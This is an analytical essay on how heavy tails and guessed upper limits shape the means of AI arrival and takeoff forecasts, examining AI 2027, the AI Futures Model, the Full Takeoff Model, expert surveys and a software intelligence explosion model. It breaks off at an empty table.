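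*On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions* (Heyde and Kou, 2004) explains why popular methods struggle to distinguish exponential from power-law tails without very large samples. *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords* (Kou, Peng and Heyde, 2013) reports that with 5,000 observations, or about 20 years of daily market data, it is very hard to distinguish a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, from T distributions with 3 to 7 degrees of freedom, which have power-law tails. At the 99.9th percentile, the confidence interval for the Laplace overlaps with those for all five T distributions.

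The order of the curves can even be misleading. After scaling to the same variance, the 99.9th percentile of the Laplace is 4.39 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 4.25 for the T distribution with 6 degrees of freedom. Up to that point, the Laplace appears to have the heavier tail, although its tail is actually lighter. By the 99.99th percentile, the T distribution is farther out, at about 6.6 standard deviations compared with 6.0 for the Laplace, but only one observation in 10,000 is that extreme.

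How much a mistake about the tail matters depends on the type of tail. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study how truncating each input's tail affects the estimated chance that a sum of many independent inputs exceeds a high threshold. With light-tailed inputs, the sum usually gets that high because many inputs are each somewhat larger than normal, so the far tail of any one input hardly matters. With power-law inputs, the usual cause is one enormous value, which truncation removes.

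For example, suppose we want the probability that 1,000 inputs with an average of 1 sum to more than 2,000. For exponential inputs, the theory requires a truncation point that grows a little faster than 2 × ln(n), or about 14 for n = 1,000 inputs. For power-law inputs, a truncation point of a few hundred can still miss almost all of that probability. These figures are rough because they come from growth rates for large numbers of inputs. An AI model that adds up the durations of several stages has the same weakness if any stage has a heavy tail.

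Huang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data and so can't produce a value larger than the largest one observed. In heavy-tailed cases it greatly understated the uncertainty, even when the sample size approached the inverse of the probability they wanted to estimate.

### Why can't a track record vindicate a tail?

Another approach is to judge forecasters rather than curves. If a forecaster's distributions have scored well on many past questions, perhaps we should also trust the tails of their other forecasts.

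A scoring rule scores a forecast distribution against the eventual outcome, and lower scores are better. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One popular proper rule, the continuous ranked probability score, integrates the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. For waiting times, the score is in years. If the true cumulative distribution is G, a forecaster who reports F does worse on average by the integral of (F − G)².

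Now suppose the fitted lognormal is the true distribution, and a forecaster moves a small share of its probability far into the future.

| Share moved | Moved to | Increase in the mean | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 years | 9.7 years | 35 days |
| 0.1% | 10,000 years | 10.0 years | 3.6 days |
| 0.01% | 100,000 years | 10.0 years | 9 hours |

The correct forecast scores about 22 years on average, so even the largest of these penalties is less than half a percent of that score. Moving a share λ of the probability to a point x years away raises the mean by about λx but adds a penalty of only about λ²x. A forecaster can therefore make the penalty as small as they like, with the same error in the mean, by moving a smaller share further away.

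No other proper scoring rule avoids the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that if a forecaster mixes a share λ of some heavier-tailed distribution into the true one, the expected penalty is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number. The penalty therefore approaches zero as λ does. But the mixture's tail still decays as slowly as the heavier distribution's, because that distribution dominates far enough out, however small its share. Rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes have the same problem.

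The theorem covers properties of the extreme tail, such as the largest possible value or how fast a power law falls. It doesn't cover the mean, which squared error can score, or quantiles, which other simple rules can score. For example, 100 resolved questions are enough to check whether about 90% of outcomes fell below a forecaster's 90th percentiles, give or take six percentage points.

Scoring the mean is possible in principle, but it takes a lot of data. If the true distribution is the fitted lognormal, it takes about 2,400 independent outcomes for the difference in average squared error between the correct mean and one ten years off to reach two standard errors. Some of those outcomes would not be known for centuries. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) similarly warns that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

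### One milestone, one date

An AI milestone arrives only once, so there is only one observation of its arrival time, and an early arrival provides almost no evidence about how long the wait might have been. For example, the Automated Coder in Lifland's forecast might have arrived at the end of 2028, three years after the starting date. The three curves fitted earlier give that date nearly the same probability density. An arrival then would favour the log-logistic over the Weibull by 1.4 to 1, and over the lognormal by only 1.03 to 1, although the lognormal has a finite mean and the log-logistic does not.

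Forecasters could pool many milestones, but only those that have already arrived have known dates. Scoring only these makes forecasters with short tails look better than they should. Including the unresolved forecasts corrects part of this bias, but each one gives only a lower bound on the milestone's date.

Expert judgement rarely fills the gap, because forecasters seldom ask for or publish anything beyond the 90th percentile. Lifland's and Ord's percentiles both stop there. An expert could name a 99th percentile, but nobody gets the feedback needed to do it well. A forecaster would need several hundred resolved questions to check whether one-in-a-hundred outcomes happen about 1% of the time.

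Evidence can still change how much probability is in the tail. After a year of rapid progress, for example, a forecaster can reasonably cut the probability after 2100 from 10% to 2%. That makes the range for the mean one fifth as wide under any given limit, but without a limit the range is still infinite.

### Can physics, theory or past cases bound the tail?

The results above apply to people who assume nothing about the tail. Engineers and insurers routinely make assumptions about tails, often with good reason, so AI forecasters might be able to do the same.

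The most convincing limits on a tail are physical. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, 2018) examines the 200 largest earthquakes that gas extraction caused around Groningen in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2015. On a suitable plot, most of the magnitudes follow the straight line of an exponential tail, but the largest ones bend away from it, as they would if magnitude had a maximum. Geophysicists already had a theory with such a maximum, and the data come close enough to it to show the bend. When the limit is far beyond the data, Beirlant and colleagues call the truncation "light" and say it is practically impossible to distinguish from no truncation.

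A distant limit may also do little to constrain the mean. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) shows that sums of truncated heavy-tailed values behave like light-tailed ones if the truncation is severe enough, and otherwise like heavy-tailed ones. A forecaster can check how much a limit helps by multiplying the probability in the tail by the distance to the limit. If people can't build AI after the Earth becomes uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now, then arrival dates have a real limit, but 1% of the probability at that point would still add ten million years to the mean.

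Limits work much better for probabilities, which can't be above 1. If the 1,321 AI researchers who estimated the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would put the average for all such researchers within 3.7 percentage points of the survey's mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. That would settle what researchers believe on average, but not how large the risk is. Dollar losses have a limit too, since people can't lose more than everything they own. Limits to AI software are harder to defend, because modellers mostly guess them.

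Extreme value theory instead uses mathematics to limit the shapes a tail can take. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an excess larger than x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ determines the tail's type. A negative ξ gives a maximum value, zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a power law. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

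This narrows the choice of curve to one family, but the mean still depends heavily on ξ. At 0.9 the average excess is 10σ, and at 0.95 it is 20σ. The log-logistic curve fitted to Lifland's numbers has a ξ of 1.004. If the true value were 0.9, an analyst would need about 1,400 observations beyond the threshold before a typical 95% interval for ξ excluded 1, or about 14,000 observations in total with the threshold at the 90th percentile. The formula is also only a limit for ever higher thresholds, and it may fit poorly at the thresholds real data allow. Huang and colleagues combined extreme value theory with the bootstrap, which improved the estimates of uncertainty but added bias. The estimates of ξ still identified the cases where the bootstrap was likely to understate the uncertainty.

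Extreme value theory suits rivers and stock markets, where the same process generates thousands of values. For AI dates, the nearest substitute is a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar, such as how long other major inventions took after the first serious attempts. A larger reference class can support estimates further into the tail, provided that the cases really are comparable and include the inventions people are still waiting for. With 29 cases, an analyst can put an upper bound on the 90th percentile, as long as the longest wait in the class has ended. Bounding the 99th percentile takes 299 cases, and analysts are unlikely to find that many inventions comparable to AGI.

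## What do published forecasts of AI arrival dates show?

People who forecast AI arrival dates have to use judgement to set the late tail, which is the probability that AI arrives much later than the median date, because they don't have hundreds of comparable inventions to learn from. Most publish a median and a range but no mean. Several have moved the upper end of the range by a decade or more while moving the median by only a year or two. The older forecasts are out of date, but their inputs are public, so readers can see which guesses produced the tail.

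### How AI 2027's models produce late dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the two Monte Carlo models behind the story's dates. Both models forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

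The simpler model extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025 the longest horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9 months. The model draws the required horizon and the doubling time from lognormal distributions.

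Each run also follows one of three growth curves. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, and another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more time.

The distribution for the required horizon has a long upper tail. Its median is 10 years, but its mean is about 10,700 years, and in one run in a hundred the horizon exceeds 59,000 years. The arrival dates are far less extreme because the model converts the horizon into a number of doublings, which grows only with the horizon's logarithm. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings, and reaching 1,200 years takes only about 7 more.

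How long those 7 doublings take depends on the growth curve. If the first doubling takes D months and the AI needs n doublings, the wait is D × n for exponential growth, 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) for superexponential growth and 10D × (1.1ⁿ − 1) for subexponential growth. With D at 4.5 months, the waits are:

| Growth curve | 10-year horizon needed | 1,200-year horizon needed | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
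| Superexponential | 3.1 years | 3.4 years | 3.75 years |
| Exponential | 6.1 years | 8.7 years | no limit |
| Subexponential | 14.0 years | 30.5 years | no limit |

These figures leave out the rest of the model, including the help that AI gives to AI research, which brings the dates forward.

The 3.75-year limit drew the sharpest criticism of the model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal points out that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date whatever horizon the AI needs. Even if the required horizon were a trillion years, the model would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When one reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

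The AI Futures Project wants a curve that reaches infinity because, if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will have no limit. But this doesn't determine how quickly the doubling times should shorten. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the longest possible wait is 7.5 years, and titotal objects that the April model fixed the rate at 10% with no uncertainty.

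Most of the very late dates therefore come from slow doubling times and the subexponential curve. A rough calculation with Lifland's inputs, again without the help from AI, gives a mean wait of about 6.8 years. The subexponential runs contribute 2 of those years, although they make up only a tenth of the total. Moving five percentage points of the runs from exponential to subexponential growth raises the mean by more than seven months and the median by about one month.

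Lifland also had doubts about using a lognormal to estimate the time horizon needed on real work, and wrote, "I'd like to have an even fatter right tail than a lognormal". But Lifland expected growth to be superexponential by the time horizons reached years. If that is right, the fatter tail would hardly matter, so the tail's effect on the forecast depends on the assumption about growth.

The other model, called benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI masters a set of AI research tasks and adds the time needed for seven further steps. Most of the steps have lognormal durations. Lifland gave one step, learning to work without ready-made feedback, a median of 6 months and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months, which implies a mean of about 21 months. The medians of the seven steps add up to 42.5 months, but titotal notes that the median of a sum of lognormals is higher than the sum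 of their medians.

Two further assumptions lengthen this model's late tail. First, the lengths of the steps are positively correlated, so a run with one long step tends to have others. Second, Lifland and Jurkovic halve the growth of computing power from 2029 and slow the human contribution to progress if no superhuman coder has arrived by about 2028, which further delays runs that are already late.

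### Thirteen years at one end, eighteen months in the middle

In May 2025 Lifland revised both models after outside criticism.

| Lifland's models | Median, April | Median, May | 90th percentile, April | 90th percentile, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | August 2027 | February 2029 | 2039 | 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 | after 2050 | 2095 |

The biggest change to the time-horizon model was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which alone added 13 months to the median. New schedules for the growth of computing power and research labour did not change the median. Lifland lists the effect of every change on the medians but not on the 90th percentiles, so a reader can't tell which assumption moved the time-horizon model's 90th percentile by 13 years.

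Lifland also published an overall forecast, which adjusts the models' results for factors they leave out. A correction four days later changed its 90th percentile from 2050 to "after 2050", which gives only a lower bound, and left the median at 2030.

A coding error also shifted the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model by about nine months. The error exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, according to a note Lifland and Jurkovic added in December 2025.

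### The AI Futures Model and its updates

The AI Futures Model replaced both models in December 2025, and its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than theirs. The AI Futures Project attributes more of that shift to better modelling than to new evidence. So a median forecast can depend heavily on a model's structure.

Lifland's judgement-based adjustments moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown model errors and possible shortages of training data. In the post, Lifland explains this change at some length but covers the 23-year increase in the 90th percentile in a single sentence. The full list of adjustments is in a supplement.

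Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. The resulting 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 covers arrival in 2051, in the year 3000 or never. Kokotajlo also replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one, which moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential trend gave 2030.

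The group runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but acknowledges that the further it extrapolates, the more likely reality is to diverge dramatically from the model.

In spring 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. According to the AI Futures Project, both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressive.

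Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the next forecasts in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Each ran the same model with their own parameters and then adjusted the results.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

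The forecasters are colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other and their medians within 26 months, but their 90th percentiles are up to 40 years apart.

Halstead's adjustment shows that a small change to a forecast can produce such a gap. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead said this "feels too confident" and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a date after January 2035. Ten percentage points is a modest correction for unknown problems, and nobody could show that five or fifteen would have been better.

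The August forecasts combined three estimates of when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed at 20, and estimated that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. If current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the growth would take 8.9 doublings and the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030.

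With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is reasonable evidence about the centre of the distribution but much weaker evidence about the late tail, because every method extends a recent growth trend and a long stall would make all three dates too early.

### When the early tail came true

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4%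 chance to an effect that large by November.

One method the forecasters used to update was to keep only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that makes a company's human researchers obsolete was February 2027. At most one in 25 of Kokotajlo's August runs could have passed this filter, so the filtered result comes entirely from the edge of the old distribution. How those runs behave depends on the tails of the input distributions, which the forecasters had the least reason to set carefully. The new forecast also rests on simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

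Evidence bearing on the early tail arrived within three months of publication. Lifland's late tail, the 10% of the forecast's probability that falls after October 2070, has no comparable test. The 2026 evidence has made such dates less likely, but it can't show whether the right 90th percentile in August was 2050 or 2070.

In the November post, Lifland and colleagues also urge companies and governments to pause or slow frontier development. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if they succeed, the actual arrival date will come from a scenario the forecast does not cover.

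### How do the models record runs that never arrive?

By construction, AI 2027's time-horizon model assigns zero probability to AI never arriving. Even with subexponential growth, the horizon passes any finite requirement if the simulation runs long enough, and Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns or major supply disruptions. The model has a finite mean, but they report only medians, modes and intervals.

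The group also publishes percentiles for the AI Futures Model. Lifland's 90th percentile of 2085 means the probability that AI never arrives is at most 10%, but it doesn't show how the remaining tail is split between late arrival and no arrival. The forecasters also had not agreed on which delays to count. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some forecasters were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. As a result, nobody can now work out how much of the tail in Lifland's December forecast came from possible political slowdowns. Since August, the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible.

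The METR model shows how much the choice of milestone can matter. It assumes that AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it, which is one of three assumptions that Kwa chose to be conservative. The model therefore gives a median date for 99% automation, but no run reaches 100%, so the median and mean arrival times for that milestone are both infinite.

The Full Takeoff Model is the one large model that publishes a mean. The researcher Tom Davidson built it to study how AI could gradually automate the economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AGI. Users supply an aggressive value, a best guess and a conservative value for each input, and the code in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* treats these as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. The Monte Carlo results summarise 10,000 samples, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive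 Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The online results, which differ slightly from the written description, give a median year for AGI of 2043 and an 80th percentile of 2071. The table lists the 90th percentile only as "≥ 2100" because 11% of runs have not fully automated the economy by then. It still gives a mean for AGI of 2051.4.

The table labels the 2051.4 figure only as "mean", but the published percentiles indicate roughly how it was calculated. Straight-line interpolation between them gives a mean of about 2053 if every unfinished run counts as 2100, and about 2047 if unfinished runs are excluded. Both estimates are slightly too late, because the true curve bends below the straight lines. So the published mean almost certainly counts unfinished runs as 2100. If the simulation had continued to 2200 and none of those runs had finished, the mean would have been about 2062 and the median would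 have stayed the same.

Davidson defines takeoff length as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, conditional on AGI before 2100. This figure leaves out runs that are unfinished in 2100 instead of capping them. Runs with slow takeoffs are more likely to be left out, so the median is probably shorter than it would be across all runs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's personal probabilities are 50% for a takeoff shorter than three years and 80% for one shorter than ten, also conditional on AGI before 2100.

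A later revision of the model, *Takeoff speeds update*, gives a mean of 2030 for full economic automation. It assumes that effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The central scenario puts full automation in 2027–28 and the conservative one in 2035. Because these dates are only seven or eight years apart, the mean is only two or three years after the central date.

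### An average answer of 784,000 years

Surveys produce far more extreme means than any of these models. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked AI researchers about arrival dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the 2023 results. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* One question was about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of those who answered it estimated how many years it would take for full automation to reach a given probability.

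| Probability of full automation | Mean answer | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 508,000 years | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| 50% | 784,000 years | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |
| 90% | 1,010,000 years | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years |

In the 50% row, the lowest 85% of answers can contribute at most 170 years to the mean. More than 99.9% of the mean therefore comes from the highest 15% of answers, and probably from a few people who entered enormous numbers, some of whom may have meant "never".

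The other half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. Their mean probability of full automation within 50 years was 25%, and their median was 10%. The mean therefore suggests earlier automation than the median does, whereas in the years table it suggests much later automation. Neither mean is a neutral summary of opinion, because averaging years gives the most weight to people who expect AI extremely late, and averaging small probabilities gives the most weight to people who think an early arrival is likely.

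Analysts produced the survey's published headline forecast by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year, and then averaging the probabilities year by year. Adamczewski explains that averaging years instead would put any given probability of the event essentially infinitely far away. The usual method of averaging probabilities limits the influence of any one respondent because a probability can't exceed 100%.

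The averaged curve still has a very long late tail. For full automation of labour, it reaches 20% probability in 2051, 50% around 2110 and 80% only in 2843. Most respondents are nearly certain that full automation will have happened by 2500, but a sceptical minority lowers the average. For a nearly equivalent question about machines that outperform people at every task, the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The difference in wording alone moves the median by about six decades and the 80th percentile by about seven centuries.

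Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median respondent's probability for each year. That curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Taking the median over years instead of probabilities gives the same curve. But Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the average, and the median discards what the minority believes about the far future.

### Why did the choice of curve barely matter?

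Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. The gamma family has two parameters, so it can match any two answers exactly but usually not all three. Minimising the squared error in the probabilities made this worse, because it gives a gap between 94% and 99% no more weight than a gap between 50% and 55%. When the curve couldn't match all three answers, it tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

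One respondent thought automation was 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. In the respondent's forecast, waits of more than 150 years contribute at least 15 years to the mean, with no upper limit. The gamma curve removed nearly all of that contribution. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

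The aggregate curve hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with "flexible" distributions, which pass smoothly through all three answers. It also hardly changed with Weibull or generalised gamma curves, or with a fitting method that gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough, but admits to not fully understanding why the effect was so small. Averaging explains part of this. Correcting the fit for the respondent above lowers that person's probability at 150 years by ten percentage points, which lowers the average for a group of 1,000 by 0.01 percentage points. The median moves even less, usually not at all.

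An aggregate curve can therefore be robust to the choice of distribution family even if its mean is not. Adamczewski compared the curves' probabilities at each year, which can differ by at most 100 percentage points. Calculating a mean multiplies the same small errors by the length of the wait. The tails of gamma curves shrink roughly exponentially, so each curve has a finite mean whatever the respondent believed. A flexible curve with no upper limit could match the gamma at all three answers and have a mean many times larger. The survey did not ask about anything beyond the 90% point, so the answers give no reason to prefer either curve.

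### An average over people is not an average over futures

The 784,000-year figure is an average of the medians of individual respondents' distributions, so it reflects disagreement between respondents. A forecasting model's mean instead reflects the uncertainty within a single distribution.

Disagreement among forecasters can be large when each person's uncertainty is small, and vice versa. If one person is certain that AI will arrive in 20 years and another is certain that it will take 2,000, their average answer is 1,010 years. If 100 people all hold the log-logistic curve fitted to Lifland's December forecast, their average answer is 6.5 years, although each person's distribution has an infinite mean.

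Averaging respondents' probabilities year by year produces a distribution whose mean equals the average of the individual means. Each person's mean wait is at least half their median wait, because at least half of their probability lies at or beyond the median. If the fitted curves keep the stated medians, the averaged distribution for respondents who answered in years therefore has a mean wait of at least 392,000 years. The published curve, which also includes respondents who answered in probabilities, still reaches 50% around 2110.

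In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of AGI before 2100 separately from the arrival year, which avoids this problem. A respondent who thinks AGI is impossible can give a low probability instead of entering an enormous number for the year.

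## What happens when a model's upper limit is a guess?

Models of how fast AI will improve often need an upper limit on capability, unlike models of when AI will arrive. Without a limit, a simulated AI that improves itself can reach infinite capability within months. Modellers usually have to guess the limit, and because improvements multiply, a modest change to the guess can change the mean output a hundredfold.

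Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is a good example because its model is small, with a core of four lines of code. Tom Davidson, who also built the Full Takeoff Model, wrote it with Houlden. In a software intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI software, the better software makes the AI a better researcher, and progress speeds up.

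### How the model works

The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power stays constant from then on, so all further progress comes from software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling in quality every three months. They divide those three months by an initial speed-up to get the first doubling time, and then update it after every doubling:

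next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

The parameter r is the return to research, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. The other parameter, p, measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
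|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Return to parallel work, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limit of software efficiency, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the last row runs from a million-fold gain to a ten-quadrillion-fold gain. The first three inputs have log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to equal ratios, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The paper's overview describes all the inputs as log-uniform. Its detailed list gives the distance to the limit a uniform distribution in orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to a log-uniform distribution for the efficiency gain.

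With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days and the second about 3% less. But r falls from 1.2 by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, where progress stops. A run that starts at 1.2 accelerates for only the first sixth of the distance to the limit, and one that starts at 3.6 accelerates for the first 72%. A more distant limit makes r fall more slowly, so the limit affects a run from the first doubling.

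If r never fell, the run with median inputs would reach infinitely good software in 11 months. Every run with r above 1 would eventually do the same, and those make up 58% of the total, so the ceiling affects far more than a few extreme runs.

Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold increase in effective computing power as one year of progress at the recent rate. At least three years of progress happen within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. They round these figures to about 60% and 20% and warn against trusting more than one significant figure. The same amounts of progress happen within four months in 41% and 12% of runs.

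The paper also concludes that progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major paradigm shift. No run could have shown otherwise, since the highest limit leaves room for only 16 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this, and note that 30 years of progress would take 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. Still, the conclusion is no stronger than the guess that there is room for at most 16 years of progress.

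### Where the 16 came from

The first of the estimate's two parts compares AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ calculations in 30 years of learning, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ calculations. That would make the AI four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and they widen this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

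The second part asks how far human learning is from the best possible learning, and multiplies seven guesses.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
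| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they cut the upper limit to 10. Adding the two parts gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and the top would have been 20 without the cut.

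The guess enters the model a second time through the return to research. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured return of about 1.4 for computer vision, then adjust it up to 4 and down to 1.7. The last adjustment lowers it to 1.2, because software will be closer to its limit by 2030. The size of this reduction assumes that the limit is about 10 orders of magnitude away. If the limit were 20 orders of magnitude away, the same reasoning would give a return of about 1.45.

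A few months earlier, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) had put the room for software improvement at 9 to 15 orders of magnitude. This only weakly supports the later range, because the note takes the gains beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden and changes only the starting point. Its estimate for computer chips is better grounded. Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit, leaves conventional chips about 6.5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for learning algorithms.

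### The dispute over the range

Commenters on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* challenged its upper limit. One questioned the guess that better learning algorithms would bring a 3- to 30-fold gain, asking, "Why not 300x, or 3 million?" Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. This commenter saw no evidence in the paper, "not even informal argument", about the limits that determine how big the explosion gets, and worried that the formal presentation would lead casual readers to overestimate how much the authors knew.

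Davidson agreed that this guess was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked how large the gains might be, and had others review the answers. He thought it fair to say that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions, and noted that Lukas Finnveden had made a similar point. But he denied that this was a flaw in the model, because the distance to the limit is very uncertain and he thought a good model's results should reflect that uncertainty.

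Davidson did not accept that the paper had no evidence about size. His best argument is that the return to research may already be below 1. In that case, which describes 42% of the model's runs, progress slows from the start and a distant ceiling makes little difference. He also argued that ten orders of magnitude is a lot by historical standards. Another reader pointed out that the historical record mostly shows how much less computing power is needed to reach a fixed level of ability, while the paper's limit concerns how much more ability the same computing power could provide. Davidson conceded the point. The same reader noted that the cost of transistors had improved by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out far worse than what evolution had produced, so they had more room to improve than something starting from the brain.

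The reader had added up the high ends and got 14, while the paper then gave 12. Davidson corrected the sum, kept 10 for the main results, and reran the model with 16 as the top of the range for gains beyond human learning. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

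Three years of progress covers only half the distance to the nearest limit in the model, so the guess about the limit has little effect on that result. Ten years of progress is impossible in the 40% of runs where the limit is less than ten orders of magnitude away. Both sides therefore have a point. The 60% figure would change little if the limit were much higher, but the model can't be used to determine how large the largest explosions would be.

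A description of the paper said it forecast exactly how big the explosion would be. Davidson later removed "exactly" and added warnings about guesswork. He kept the simulation because it lets critics enter their own limits and see what changes.

### Two more orders of magnitude

The paper reports probabilities of passing thresholds, but an expected efficiency gain would be much more sensitive to the ceiling. The calculation here covers only one input, the gain if software reached its limit. It is not the model's output, because many runs slow almost to a stop long before that limit.

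If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from a to b orders of magnitude away, the median gain is 10^((a+b)/2) and the mean gain is

(10^b − 10^a) / ((b − a) × ln 10).

| Range, in orders of magnitude | Median gain | Mean gain | Mean number of orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
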